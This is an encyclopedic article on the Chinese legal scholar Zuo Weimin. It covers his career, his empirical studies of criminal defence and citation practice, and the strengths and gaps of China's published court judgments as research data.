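# Zuo Weimin: the career and work of a Chinese scholar of criminal procedure, empirical legal research and AI in the courts

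## Education, posts and honours

Zuo Weimin (左卫民) is a Chinese legal scholar who has taught at Sichuan University in Chengdu since 1988. He works on criminal procedure, the courts and empirical legal research. From 2018 he also wrote about artificial intelligence in Chinese courts, arguing that official enthusiasm for the systems far exceeded their usefulness to judges.

Much of the software in Chinese courts does procedural work, such as finding earlier cases, transcribing courtroom speech, or applying a common standard of evidence to police and prosecutors. A scholar who has spent a career studying how judges and prosecutors handle such tasks is well placed to ask whether a program helps them, which is why a specialist in criminal procedure takes part in debates about AI. On 30 October 2022, more than four thousand people watched online as Zuo lectured on whether the era of AI judges would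 come. According to Nankai University Law School's *Will the Era of AI Judges Come?* (2022), the host's dean, Song Hualin, credited him with outstanding work in criminal procedure and with leading the way in digital and empirical jurisprudence. Zuo himself was cautious, saying that AI in China was not yet used to decide cases and that its active use was in auxiliary work.

### Basic terms

Criminal procedure is the law governing how the state investigates, prosecutes and tries crimes, and how appeals proceed. China's Criminal Procedure Law is nicknamed the "little constitution". Zhang and Shan (2024) explain in *Fourth Amendment to the Criminal Procedure Law* that it draws the line between the powers of the police and judicial authorities and the rights of suspects and defendants, much as a constitution does between state power and citizens' rights. The national legislature passed the law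 in 1979 and amended it in 1996, 2012 and 2018, all during Zuo's time at Sichuan University. The first amendment made trials more adversarial and allowed lawyers to take part at the investigation stage. The second added rules against forced self-incrimination and illegally obtained evidence, and the third established leniency for defendants who admit guilt and accept punishment. A draft fourth amendment of 55 articles went to the legislature's standing committee on 2 November 2026, according to *我国拟修改刑事诉讼法 更好促进司法公正*, a report on the Sichuan news site 川观新闻.

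Doctrinal legal research, the mainstream method in Chinese law schools, interprets and organises legal rules and concepts. Empirical legal research uses fieldwork, case files or statistics to study how law works in practice. For example, a doctrinal scholar asks which kinds of evidence the 2012 rule on illegally obtained evidence covers, while an empirical scholar asks how often judges exclude evidence under it.

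The Supreme People's Court (SPC) is China's highest court and also sets policy for the lower courts. A parallel set of offices, the procuratorates, handles prosecution and is headed by the Supreme People's Procuratorate. "Smart court" is the official name for a court whose filing, trial and management run on digital systems, including AI. *Judicial Reform and Future Court in AI Era*, an enthusiastic 2019 lecture notice from Xi'an Jiaotong University, credits a few years of building smart courts with making filing, trial and enforcement networked, open and intelligent. It also calls China a world leader, citing the internet courts of Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou, which conduct whole cases online.

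### Training and early promotion

The fullest account of Zuo's early career is the Chinese-language entry in Sichuan University Law School's *Introduction of Faculties(Senior Titled) in SCU Law School* (2010). The web page is dated 9 July 2010, but parts of the text are probably older, because the newest books in Zuo's entry date from 2007 and a colleague's entry counts articles only up to January 2008. The posts listed for Zuo are therefore best dated to about 2008 to 2010.

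An English version, Sichuan University Law School's *Zuo weimin* (2010), is unreliable. It dates the start of his graduate study to 1955 instead of 1995, the year in the Chinese text, and translates the name of the People's Court Daily, the court system's newspaper, as the People's Daily. It calls Zuo "Director of the China Law Society", although the Chinese title means only a member of that society's council. It also credits him with "hundreds" of articles, while the figure in the Chinese text is more than a hundred.

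Zuo studied in the law department of what is now Southwest University of Political Science and Law, in Chongqing, from 1981 to 1988. The entry lists only a bachelor's degree in law for those seven years. Gu Peidong, later a colleague at Sichuan, entered the same school in October 1978 and had a bachelor's degree by December 1981. Tang Lei, another colleague, studied in its criminal investigation department from 1982 to 1986, according to Sichuan University Law School's *Tang Lei* (2010). About three years of Zuo's time there are therefore unexplained. He may have done graduate study without receiving a degree, but that is a guess.

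He joined Sichuan University in 1988 and became an associate professor in 1992 and a full professor in 1994. The Chinese entry describes the promotions as *poge* (破格), a term for advancement outside the normal requirements, such as years of service; the English version omits it. For comparison, Yang Suiquan, a civil lawyer in the same school, took a master's degree in 1984 and became a professor at Sichuan in 1998.

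At that point Zuo had neither a master's degree nor a doctorate, so his promotion presumably rested on his publications. The earliest book in the entry, on the values and structure of criminal procedure, came out in 1994. He took both degrees at Southwest between 1995 and 1999, while keeping his post as a professor in Chengdu.

### National honours

Between 1997 and 2004 Zuo received several titles from ministries and learned bodies. Chinese universities feature such titles prominently in professors' biographies, but outsiders need some explanation of what they mean.

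| Year | Honour | Awarding body | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | "Cross-Century Outstanding Talents", first group | Ministry of Education | A selection of promising academics in the humanities and social sciences, made with the coming century in view |
| 2000 | Young Teacher Award, first round | Ministry of Education | A national award for younger university teachers |
| 2001 | Special government allowance | State Council, China's cabinet | A state stipend for experts |
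| 2003 | Academic and technical leader | Sichuan Province | A provincial title for leading figures in a field |
| 2004 | "New Century Hundred, Thousand and Ten Thousand Talents Project", first group | Ministry of Personnel | A tiered list of talent, on which Zuo stood at the national level |
| 2004 (apparently) | Fourth "Ten Outstanding Young Jurists" | China Law Society | A title for ten younger legal scholars in each round |

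The jurists' title is undated in the entry but appears directly below the item for 2004, hence the "apparently". In 2001 Zuo also became a supervisor of doctoral students, an appointment that did not come automatically with a chair in China.

The State Council allowance was fairly common among senior staff. Gu, Yang and the criminal procedure scholar Long Zongzhi, who all have entries on the same faculty page, also received it. The China Law Society's award was harder to get. Gu had won it in 1992, but Yang was only nominated for a similar title. Hosts were still introducing Zuo by this award more than a decade later. None of his six honours was for a particular finding or method. They show that ministries and fellow lawyers rated him highly before he was known for writing on AI, but not what they thought of any one argument.

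### Visits and money from abroad

Zuo was a visiting scholar at Yale, Columbia and Harvard, and at the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law in Germany. The faculty entry does not list the dates or length of the visits or what he studied, so there is too little evidence to attribute his turn to empirical work to any one of them.

Zuo's department, the procedure law section at Sichuan University, had only eleven staff, but according to an undated description by the law school it ran about ten projects with foreign partners and funders, including the Ford Foundation and the Asia Foundation. Its teachers went to Yale, Columbia, the Max Planck Institute and Nagasaki University, and about a dozen Fulbright professors visited Sichuan. Zuo himself worked on Ford Foundation projects and on a study of summary criminal procedure under a legal cooperation programme between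 China and the European Union. He also had a major grant from China's National Social Science Fund for research on resolving social disputes.

Zuo's link with Columbia appears again on 8 April 2016, when he and Benjamin Liebman, who directed Columbia's centre for Chinese legal studies, both lectured at a law school in Nanjing. Southeast University's *Professor Zuo Weiming from the law school of Sichuan University* (2016), which misspells his name, records that Zuo analysed the problems of China's judicial reform and that Liebman compared Chinese and American courts, including their caseloads and the position of judges.

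### Offices, advisory posts and access

By about 2010 Zuo chaired the law school's professors' committee, through which senior academics help run the faculty, and directed a research centre on judicial reform. He was also executive deputy dean of the Graduate School, a post that usually involves the daily management of postgraduate education across a university, and he still held it in April 2016.

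Outside the university, he was a vice-president of both the Sichuan Law Society and the criminal procedure society within the China Law Society. He was also an adviser on the academic committee of the People's Court Daily's publisher, and served on the expert consultant committees of the Supreme People's Procuratorate and the Sichuan provincial procuratorate.

Others at Sichuan held similar posts. Long Zongzhi was also a vice-president of the criminal procedure society and advised both the SPC and the Supreme People's Procuratorate. But Long had been a senior military prosecutor, and Gu Peidong had founded a law firm, while Zuo's entry lists no work as a judge, prosecutor or practising lawyer. He gained access to the institutions he studied through academic posts and joint research.

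The best evidence that Zuo had a working tie with the courts is a project from 2011. In October 2010 the Supreme People's Court (SPC) set up a group to plan research for the court system, and after two rounds of review the group chose ten major topics in the theory of adjudication. Sichuan University's humanities bulletin reported in 2011 that one of these, a "case guidance system with Chinese characteristics", went to Zuo and Chen Mingguo, a vice-president of the Sichuan High People's Court. Under case guidance, the SPC publishes selected decisions for lower courts to consult in cases with similar facts. As one of the most senior judges in the province, Chen could plausibly have helped Zuo reach judges and records, but the bulletin does not mention files or interviews, so it is uncertain how much access the partnership gave him.

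There is less evidence of Zuo's dealings with prosecutors. An institution may ask members of its expert committee for advice, but membership gives them no right to see case files. The criminal procedure society offers looser contact. At its annual conference in Changchun on 8 November 2025, a deputy prosecutor general, Miao Shengming, urged in an address to the opening ceremony that the coming amendment of the Criminal Procedure Law help carry out the Communist Party's plans for the legal system, according to the Supreme People's Procuratorate's *SPP* (2025). Scholars at such a meeting hear directly what prosecutors want from the next law. Zuo's vice-presidency is on record some fifteen years earlier, however, so the conference is not evidence of his own dealings in 2025.

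### Changjiang professor and dean

Zuo had become a Changjiang Scholar Distinguished Professor by April 2016, when Southeast University introduced him by that title. The exact year of his appointment is unclear, but it came after the faculty entry. The Changjiang (Yangtze River) scheme is the Ministry of Education's programme of prestigious professorships at Chinese universities, and it ranks well above the talent lists of the late 1990s.

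He also became dean of Sichuan University's law school. Tang Lei was dean in July 2010 and still held the post in August 2011. Zuo was dean by 30 October 2022, the date of the Nankai lecture. He had probably taken over at least three years earlier, because a lecture programme for July 2019 lists him as dean. The programme is weaker evidence because it comes from a repost, 学术之路's *四川大学法学院2019年实证法律研究系列讲座汇编* (2021).

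The university's institute for empirical legal research and the law school's research centre for big data and AI law hosted the programme, so Sichuan already had institutions devoted to the two fields for which Zuo is known outside criminal procedure. The guests included Jens Frankenreiter, of a Max Planck institute in Bonn, who spoke on text as data for legal research, and Holger Spamann of Harvard, who spoke on replication, the repeating of a study to see whether its results hold. Zuo lectured on empirical research in law on the afternoon of 13 July.

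On 3 July 2024 Zuo gave the keynote at a seminar in Hong Kong on courts and judges. He spoke about judicial reform in local courts "from an External Perspective". The University of Hong Kong's *The 4th Academic Seminar on "Law, Courts, and Judges in Comparative Perspective"* (2024) lists him as a professor at Sichuan University's law school but not as dean. It gives the host, Fu Hualing, a dean's title, which suggests that Zuo was no longer dean by then, though it does not prove it.

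## Criminal procedure and the turn to field research, from 1994

Between 1994 and 2007 Zuo's books moved from the ideas behind criminal procedure to how Chinese institutions carry it out, as the titles in his Sichuan University Law School faculty entry show. *Value and Structure* (1994) was billed as a "dual analysis" of criminal procedure, covering the values it should serve and the way it is built. He then turned to courts as institutions, with a book on the modernisation of the court system in 2000 and one on the Supreme People's Court in 2004. *Summary Criminal Procedure* (2005) covered the shortened trials that Chinese courts use for simpler cases. The word "empirical" first appears in a title in 2007, in a study of how Chinese criminal procedure operates.

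Titles are weak evidence of method, and Zuo wrote some of these books with others. The articles are better evidence, and they suggest that the two kinds of work overlapped for a time. In the same year as the book on summary procedure, Zuo (2005), in *刑事诉讼的经济分析*, an economic analysis of criminal procedure, was still arguing from first principles, which required no fieldwork. Zuo argued that because people weigh costs against benefits and resources are scarce, a state should get the greatest benefit from criminal proceedings at the lowest cost. Zuo divided the economy of procedure in two, according to whether it concerns the power of the state or the rights of the individual. On this account, proceedings have grown more expensive since ancient times because states that once cared mainly about exercising power at low cost came to give weight to rights as well. Zuo argued that China's system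 needed further reform to serve both.

### The citation count of 2013

Eight years later Zuo applied the new method to the discipline itself. In *从引证看中国刑事诉讼法学研究*, Zuo (2013) used citations to examine whether scholars of criminal procedure really engage with one another's work. The study covered every criminal procedure paper published in the *Chinese Journal of Law* (法学研究), a leading Chinese law journal, from 1985 to 2009, except reviews and short commentaries. The 143 papers contained 2,159 citations, or 15.1 per paper.

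The average rose from 0.76 citations per paper in 1985–1989 to 35.45 in 2005–2009. It was still below the averages in two leading journals from neighbouring fields, 55.31 in *Sociological Studies* (2005–2009) and 39.12 in *Economic Research Journal* (2007–2009). The gap was proportionally wider for literature reviews, which averaged 4.67 citations in the criminal procedure papers of 2005–2009, against 14.00 in sociology and 15.57 in economics. Zuo remarked that two to four citations hardly make a literature review.

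The papers also drew on a narrow range of reading. Over the 25 years, 95.23% of citations were to legal works, and 87.23% of those were to works on criminal procedure. More than a third of the few citations from outside law were to philosophy, which Zuo took as a sign that speculative theory was in fashion, although citations of sociology had grown in the last decade. Foreign law was a popular subject, but the sources were mostly second-hand. There were 988 citations about other countries or regions, but only 202 to works in a foreign language. Of the 140 citations about Germany, three were to texts in German. The most-cited translated books were largely textbooks.

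To measure depth, Zuo sorted the citations by how the author used the cited work and, separately, by whether the author openly disagreed with it.

| Kind of citation | What the author does | 1985–2009 | 1985–1989 | 2005–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | Cites a work to back up a point, without discussing it | 82.35% | 48.48% | 87.26% |
| Discussing | Explains, analyses or assesses the work | 16.12% | 39.39% | 12.56% |
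| Applying | Uses its ideas as a tool or framework | 1.53% | about 12% | about 0.2% |
| Opposing (separate count) | States disagreement with the work | 10.19% | 34.48% | 6.55% |

Only 13 of the 143 papers contained any citation of the applying kind. Zuo concluded that scholars in the field mostly ignored one another's work and published without building on earlier research. In Zuo's view, an author who cites a work for support has often already settled on a conclusion and is looking for others who agree.

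The figures show a low level of open disagreement. The decline is less certain, because the early percentages rest on very few citations. The papers of 1985, 1986, 1987 and 1989 contained only 24 citations in total. Multiplying the shares by the average number of citations per paper shows that opposing citations rose from about one for every four papers in the late 1980s to more than two per paper by 2005–2009. Discussing citations rose from roughly 0.3 to 4.5 per paper. Authors were disagreeing in print more often, but they were adding supporting references much faster. Zuo acknowledged that early authors may have debated one another without citing anyone, which is a further reason not to conclude from the citations that scholars argued more in the 1980s.

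Zuo deliberately chose a single journal whose citation standards were among the best in Chinese law, because counting citations measures exchange only where authors cite what they have used. The count covers all the journal's criminal procedure papers, so it gives a reliable picture of what that journal printed. Extending the result to the whole field takes more guesswork. Zuo noted that Chinese law papers in a national index averaged 9.42 citations in 2000–2004, about a third of the journal's figure for criminal procedure, and inferred that criminal procedure papers nationally might average only about 12 even in 2005–2009. But the national figure covers all branches of law, so the estimate depends on criminal procedure being typical of them. The study also leaves out books, conferences and disputes in other journals, where scholars may be blunter.

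The comparison with sociology and economics has a larger gap. Zuo compared the number and range of citations in those fields but not their depth, explaining that he would need to know the two subjects better to classify them. The study therefore does not show whether criminal procedure scholars argue with one another less than sociologists or economists do.

### How many defendants have a lawyer

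The fullest example of Zuo's empirical work is *刑事辩护率* (Zuo and Zhang 2019), a study with Zhang Lianhan, a colleague at Sichuan. They tried to find out what share of criminal defendants have a lawyer at trial, and which defendants go without. Official statistics were too coarse to answer these questions. Earlier research, often on small local samples, put the share with a lawyer at 20–30%, and in 2016 a commercial database company announced a figure of 14%, which other analysts disputed.

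Zuo and Zhang gathered 54,409 first-instance criminal judgments from Sichuan for 2015 and 2016, mostly from China Judgements Online, the SPC's national website for court judgments. They also conducted interviews, including some on visits to two districts of the province in 2016 and 2017. After they removed duplicates, blank files and unreadable documents, 26,992 defendants remained for 2015 and 37,886 for 2016. Of these, 25.6% had at least one lawyer in 2015 and 22.8% in 2016.

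Many judgments never reached the internet, however: 52.1% of the province's first-instance criminal cases were missing in 2015 and 38.4% in 2016. Some were absent by law, above all cases against juveniles, who must have a lawyer. Others were under appeal or simply late. Zuo and Zhang assumed that juvenile cases made up 5% of the total, all with lawyers, and that the other missing cases resembled the published ones. The corrected rate is then

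overall rate = 0.95 × published rate + 0.05 × 100%

which gives 29.3% for 2015 and 26.7% for 2016. They chose 5% as a cautious figure, since other evidence put juveniles at anywhere from 5% to about 11%. At 10%, the 2015 rate would be about 33%. The assumption about the remaining cases is harder to test. If defendants who appeal are more likely to have had a lawyer at trial, which is plausible, the true rate was higher again.

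The differences behind the average matter more than the average itself. Basic courts, the lowest level, try most criminal cases, while intermediate courts try the most serious ones.

| Published first-instance cases, Sichuan | With a lawyer, 2015 | With a lawyer, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate courts | 89.6% | 91.1% |
| Basic courts | 23.6% | 21.6% |
| Basic courts, ordinary procedure | 35.0% | 34.7% |
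| Basic courts, summary procedure | 14.2% | 12.0% |
| Intentional homicide | 87.6% | 83.1% |
| Corruption and bribery | 73.5% | 74.6% |
| Illegally taking deposits from the public | 73.3% | 70.5% |
| Drug offences | 28.2% | 21.6% |
| Theft | 12.3% | 10.6% |

The law explains much of the gap between the two levels of court. The state must appoint a lawyer for any defendant who has none and may face life imprisonment or death. In Sichuan's intermediate courts, the share of defendants with appointed lawyers was higher in places where a smaller share hired their own, with a correlation of −0.829 in 2015 and −0.889 in 2016. Basic courts had no such requirement, and the two rates there were barely related. Across all the published cases, more than nine in ten defendants with a lawyer had hired their own.

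Money seems to explain much of the rest. Defendants accused of bribery or illegal fundraising nearly always paid for their own lawyers, while those accused of theft mostly had none. The charge is only a rough proxy for wealth, since penalties also differ. Drivers charged with traffic offences may be able to afford a lawyer but see little point in hiring one when the sentence is likely to be short. Richer parts of the province did not have clearly higher rates of representation, and the correlation with output per head was only 0.19 in 2015. Zuo and Zhang pointed to the mix of cases, since Chengdu, the wealthy provincial capital, has many thefts and snatchings, and defendants in those cases rarely have lawyers anywhere.

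To find out why some defendants had no lawyer, Zuo and Zhang examined 21 homicide cases from 2016 and talked to officials. All the cases were attempts or abandoned attempts in which nobody died. The average sentence was six years, but some were much heavier. In one case in the city of Yibin, the principal offender had an appointed lawyer, while two accomplices had none and received 10 and 13 years. The legal test was part of the problem, as police told the researchers that they found it hard to judge in advance whether a suspect "may" face life imprisonment or death. Some officers called the legal aid centre for every homicide to protect themselves from blame, but were less sure what to do about other crimes that carry the death penalty.

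Zuo and Zhang recommended spending more public money on criminal defence and changing the rules so that a defendant's poverty would count heavily in deciding when the state must appoint a lawyer.

### Judges and their committees

Several of Zuo's other studies examined the working habits of judges. One concerned the rules that let a defendant ask a court to exclude illegally obtained evidence. *Judicial Big Data and Big-Data-Based Legal Research in China* (Zuo and Wang, 2020) reports that courts opened an inquiry in only 40–50% of the cases in which a defendant applied for one. Judges explained in interviews that they did not want such applications and tended to persuade defendants to withdraw them or not to file. The percentage probably understates the obstacle, because it excludes defendants whom judges talked out of applying.

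In *省级统管地方法院法官任用改革审思*, Zuo (2015) found that, in practice, the court itself and the Communist Party group at the same level usually decided who became a judge. Higher courts and other outside bodies took part only in choosing court leaders. The arrangement cost little and generally produced competent judges, but it left room for local favouritism. China was then moving control over local courts' staff and budgets up to the provinces. Zuo expected the change to curb localism but warned that provincial officials would know less about the candidates and that the process would cost more. Zuo proposed limited centralisation, with some powers delegated back down.

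Since the 1990s, scholars had disagreed over whether adjudication committees, the highest decision-making bodies within Chinese courts, helped or harmed judicial independence. In 2016 Zuo published an empirical study of how the committees work, again using interviews. Wang Lungang and Liu Sida also took an empirical approach in *基层法院审判委员会压力案件决策的实证研究* (2017), in which they thank Zuo for comments. They read nearly 600 records of committee meetings at one county court from 2003 to 2012 and interviewed its judges. They found that in cases under political or social pressure, the committee looked for a judgment that all sides could accept while staying within the law, a practice that the old dispute about independence hardly described.

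### The argument with doctrinal scholars

Most Chinese legal scholars remained doctrinal, and many doubted that such work was legal research. According to Zuo and Wang, these scholars treated approaches such as the sociology of law as an "outsider" to legal science. The objection draws on a distinction that Zuo and Wang trace to the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A legal theorist takes the view of someone inside the system, who treats its rules as reasons for acting, while a sociologist observes what people do from outside. On this view, a lawyer can't learn when the law requires judges to exclude evidence by counting how often they exclude it. Zuo and Wang name no Chinese opponent when they present this argument, so the doctrinal case appears here as its critics describe it.

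They accept much of it. Empirical data cannot pass directly into legal theory, they write, because social science is concerned with what is true and legal science with what is correct under the rules. Courts even use legal criteria to decide what counts as a fact. Their answer relies on the Finnish scholar Kaarlo Tuori, who says legal science has "dual citizenship" because it is both a legal and a scientific practice. Facts about the world enter legal argument as premises of court decisions and of interpretations of the law. Empirical research can supply those premises, measure what a law has achieved and explain how judges and lawyers behave.

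Zuo and Zhang's study of defence lawyers found that few theft defendants have one, but this does not prove that the state owes them one. That conclusion also requires the principle that access to a defence should not depend on wealth, which cannot be established by studying judgments, however many. But Zuo and Zhang's interviews with police also exposed a defect in a legal test, and finding such defects is part of doctrinal scholarship. A scholar working only from the text might see that "may be sentenced to death" is vague, but it took fieldwork to learn that officers were applying the test by the name of the crime.

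Other doubts came from within empirical research. Chen (2017), in *Empirical Law and Economics Scholarship in China*, valued quantitative work but warned that it is expensive and that scholars may choose topics because data exist. Chen added that courts do not choose at random which judgments to publish, so conclusions drawn from them may be biased. Chen also defended close study of single cases, which needs less training and can draw in judges and practising lawyers. Zuo's own work addresses some of these concerns. Zuo and Zhang estimated what was missing from their set of judgments and also conducted interviews, and Zuo and Wang hold that large datasets will not replace small studies. Zuo and Wang also sharply criticize data without ideas, which they compare to "boring investigation reports".

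### Revising the Criminal Procedure Law

Zuo (2024) returned to legislation in *如何展开刑诉法的第四次修改?*, an article in Peking University's law journal 中外法学 that used the history of earlier amendments to the Criminal Procedure Law to predict how the coming fourth one would proceed. Zuo described the 1979 law as taking China from "0" to "1", and each amendment since then as a step from "1" to "1.1" or "1.2". The state had led this process, and reforms had entered the law once there was enough agreement on them. Zuo expected the fourth amendment to follow the same pattern, with "small" or even "minor" changes that would not turn the law into a comprehensive code. It would probably add rules for digital proceedings and for cases with a foreign element, along with reforms that had already proved successful or won general support.

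The forecast rests on only three earlier amendments, and it is debatable whether all of them were small steps, since the first changed so much. The part about codification fits events so far, as the draft of November 2026 amends the existing law rather than replacing it with a code. Whether the draft's 55 articles amount to a small revision depends on what they change, and they may still change themselves, because the legislature's standing committee usually reads a bill more than once before voting on it.

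## Published judgments as research data, from 2013

Zuo and Zhang could study defence lawyers across a whole province because Chinese courts had begun posting their judgments on a single public website. Until then, scholars studying what courts did could visit a few of them or use official statistics. Yearbooks and the courts' annual work reports gave totals but not the judgments behind them, so outsiders could not check how officials had counted. The SPC's guiding cases gave more detail, but there were only about a hundred, in summary form.

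In December 2009 the SPC allowed courts to put most judgments on the internet, and on 28 June 2013 it released the first 50 of its own on China Judgements Online. From 1 January 2014, new rules required courts at every level to upload their judgments within seven working days of their taking effect. Zuo and Wang, who recount this history in their 2020 article, put the collection at about 32.5 million documents in August 2017 and 74.4 million in August 2019. They called it the largest public collection of judgments in the world.

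### What judgments added to official statistics

Zuo and Wang use "judicial big data" to mean the mass of digital court records, above all published judgments, that computers can analyse. Having so many judgments lets researchers detect rare events and small differences. The detail in them is just as important. A judgment may record the charge, the defence, the evidence and the court's reasons, and researchers can turn any of these into variables of their own choosing, whereas a yearbook limits them to the categories that officials picked.

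Zuo and Wang also thought judgments more objective than official statistics, because trial courts upload the original texts, while statistics pass through bodies with political and managerial interests. They called the judgments "non-reactive", a social-science term for data that do not change because someone is observing them. This is their weakest claim, because a judge who knows that a judgment will go online may write it more guardedly, even if downloading it later does not change the text.

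### Faults in the early studies

Zuo and Wang held that a study with a large sample counted as big-data research only if its methods suited data on that scale. By this standard, they found most Chinese work closer to popular science than to scholarship. Some articles discussed how lawyers might use big data without using any. Others sorted judgments into categories, reported the percentages and went straight to recommendations.

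Most researchers also extracted only what was easy to find. Judgments state in a fixed place and form whether a defendant had a lawyer, so a program can find this with a regular expression, a search pattern for set wording. Zuo and Wang's examples of this kind of extraction include Zuo's own study of defence lawyers. Claims, evidence and reasoning are worded in many different ways, and scholars still identify them manually. Zhang, for example, read 1,545 documents one by one to see how courts used guiding cases.

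The statistics were mostly simple. Zuo and Wang cite Shen's survey of law articles published in a leading journal from 2010 to 2014. It found that 90% used descriptive measures such as averages and frequencies, while 30% used regression, correlation or hypothesis tests. Descriptive measures can show that two things occur together in a set of judgments, but they seldom show why.

Zuo and Wang's last complaint was that researchers lacked ambition and used data to confirm what they already believed, so their conclusions were unsurprising. A study by Wang of 3.03 million judgments was one of the few exceptions. It looked for "symbolic" legislation in criminal procedure.

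Researchers' lack of training was part of the problem. They could not download millions of judgments one at a time, so they used crawlers, programs that collect pages automatically. The crawlers slowed the site for everyone else, and the SPC's technicians added verification codes to block them. Researchers who got past the codes still had to remove blank and duplicate files and decide what to count. In their study of labour contract disputes, Cheng and Ke listed five possible results for a worker who sued and counted four as wins. A stricter definition would have produced a lower success rate from the same judgments.

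### Which judgments are missing

The published records have gaps that better training would not fill. The site covers the work of courts, so police investigations and prosecutors' decisions appear only where a judgment mentions them. Many judgments are also missing, which Zuo and Wang say creates two kinds of bias. "Systematic bias" comes from cases that by law stay offline, such as those involving state secrets, juvenile crime, divorce or most mediated settlements. "Random bias" comes from judgments that courts may publish but have not, because the case is under appeal or staff are late in posting them.

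The second label is misleading, because a statistician would call the gaps random only if every judgment were equally likely to be missing, and appealed cases probably differ from the rest. Courts also vary in how diligently they post judgments. According to figures from Ma, Yu and He, cited by Zuo and Wang, courts in Shaanxi put 78.14% of their judgments online in 2014–2015 and those in Tibet 15.17%. By July 2019, Sichuan's courts had posted 1.43 million documents from 2017 and 2018, against 2.16 million closed cases, or about 66%.

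A collection that is roughly that complete can mislead. Suppose a province sentences 1,000 people for one offence, and its courts publish minor cases far more often than serious ones.

| Invented figures | Defendants | Average sentence | Share published | Defendants in published judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor cases | 800 | 1 year | 75% | 600 |
| Serious cases | 200 | 6 years | 25% | 50 |
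| All cases | 1,000 | 2.0 years | 65% | 650 |

A researcher who averages the published sentences gets (600 × 1 + 50 × 6) ÷ 650, or about 1.4 years, when the true figure is 2.0. Collecting more judgments chosen in the same way would not correct the error.

Missing judgments distort counts of rare outcomes even more. Chinese courts acquitted 294 people in 2025, according to the SPC's work report of March 2026. If a hundred of those judgments stayed offline, a count from the website would fall by about a third, while a hundred missing convictions would make no visible difference. The courts also let prosecutors withdraw charges against 1,235 people that year. A count of acquittals would leave these people out even if every judgment were public.

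### Repairs and their limits

Zuo and Wang did not expect a complete collection soon. They advised researchers to choose questions for which the published cases are fairly complete, such as those about a particular region or type of case, and to be wary of the rest. Reports on divorce drawn from the website, for example, call for caution because courts settle most divorces by mediation and seldom publish the results.

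Where gaps remain, a researcher can reweight the data. Zuo and Wang's example is a survey of American users of the Xbox games console, 93% of them men, that still predicted the result of the 2012 presidential election. The researchers divided respondents into groups and gave each group its proper weight in the electorate, a technique called post-stratification. In the invented province, someone who knew from official statistics that a fifth of cases were serious could calculate

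corrected average = 0.8 × 1 year + 0.2 × 6 years = 2.0 years

and recover the truth. But this works only if the published cases in each group resemble the unpublished ones. If courts withheld the harshest serious cases, so that the 50 published ones averaged four years instead of six, the corrected figure would be 1.6 years. Zuo and Zhang's correction for Sichuan has the same weakness.

Zuo and Wang's second remedy was more statistics and computer science. They recommended natural language processing, software that handles varied wording, to catch cases that a keyword search would miss. A search for "confess", for example, will miss a suspect whose family seized him and handed him to the police. They also wanted lawyers to learn methods for separating cause from correlation.

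The other two remedies were less technical. One was to keep doing small studies, because interviews and close reading reveal the politics, social setting and workings of courts that large datasets leave out. The other was theory. Zuo and Wang admired a finding by Holger Spamann, a guest lecturer at Sichuan in 2019, and his colleagues. In their experiment, precedent influenced judges from common-law countries less than judges from civil-law countries. Lawyers would have expected the opposite, so the result gives theorists something to explain. Because it came from an experiment, however, it is better evidence for the value of well-designed research than for that of large collections of judgments.

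### What a judgment leaves out

Even a complete set of judgments would have only partly satisfied Zuo. In *热与冷* ("Heat and Cold"), Zuo (2019) argued that the information in a judgment is a small and often unimportant part of what went into the decision. The real reasons may be in the discussions of the panel that heard the case, in those of the adjudication committee if the case went that far, or in the judge's internal report, none of which goes online. Zuo added that outsiders cannot tell from the published text what political and social considerations lie behind it.

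The county court records studied by Wang Lungang and Liu Sida support this, at least for cases under outside pressure, where the committee sought an outcome acceptable to all sides. The judgment in such a case would give legal reasons, possibly sound ones, but they would not explain why the court chose that outcome over another lawful one. Records from one county cannot show how often this happens, and most cases probably attract no such pressure. The argument also matters less for some research, because judgments are decent evidence of the sentence passed or whether the defendant had a lawyer, though poor evidence of why the judge decided as he did.

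Zuo also warned that publication varied by type of case. Drunk-driving judgments were fairly complete, but too few judgments in official corruption cases and citizens' suits against government bodies went online. Later estimates also found that administrative cases, meaning suits against the government, were published less often than criminal cases. *Missing Cases in China's Courts* (Wu and Yang, 2026) describes a project whose members include Benjamin Liebman, who had lectured alongside Zuo in 2016. The team estimates that courts published about 68% of criminal cases, 57% of administrative cases and 40% of civil cases from 2013 to 2018. The civil figure was lowest partly for reasons of privacy.

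The project's method estimates how many cases are missing from each court, a figure Zuo and Wang lacked. Each division of a court numbers its cases in order through the year. If *k* judgments are online and the highest case number among them is *m*, the standard estimate of the total is *m* + *m*/*k* − 1. For example, if 60 judgments were online and the highest number were 120, the estimate would be 121 cases, about half of them published. Compared with 110 known totals, the estimates had a median error of 4.1% for criminal cases and 9.5% for civil and administrative ones. The method does not show what the missing judgments contain.

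### Fewer judgments after 2020

Zuo nevertheless believed in 2019 that data was a Chinese strength. Zuo wrote that European courts generally kept their judgments offline, and that in America at least 90% of serious criminal cases ended in plea bargains, while juries gave no reasons in the rest. In Zuo's view, China had the largest collection of judgments and was scanning decades of paper files, and its courts were more open to publication. The yearly figures soon provided evidence against the claim about openness.

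| Year | Documents published on China Judgements Online |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 19.2 million |
| 2021 | 14.9 million |
| 2022 | 10.4 million |
| 2023, to late December | 5.11 million |
| 2024 | about 9.7 million |
| 2025 | 10.98 million |

The figures to 2023 come from an SPC statement of 22 December 2023, available in English in Pekingnology's *China's highest court defends restricting online publication of effective judgments* (2023). The 2024 figure is calculated from the 2025 total and the 13.3% rise, both given in the 2026 work report. Publication has about doubled from its low point but is still well below the peak.

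The low point looks worse when measured against caseloads. Courts concluded 45.27 million cases in 2023, according to the SPC's work report for that year, so they published roughly 11 documents for every hundred cases. The figure for 2025 is about 30 per hundred, but the SPC has since changed how it counts mediated cases, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it was.

Officials also took down judgments that were already online. ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, cited a media report that at least 11 million cases had disappeared over three months in early 2021, though some may have returned. Dui Hua (2021), a human rights group, found that in July that year the site lost every judgment on crimes of endangering state security. An earlier search had found more than 640. Wu and Yang estimated that more than 600,000 criminal judgments were lost between 2020 and 2021, and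 judged the deletions somewhat haphazard rather than systematically political. Even haphazard removal is a serious problem for research, because two scholars who run the same search a year apart may get different cases, and the second cannot check the first one's result.

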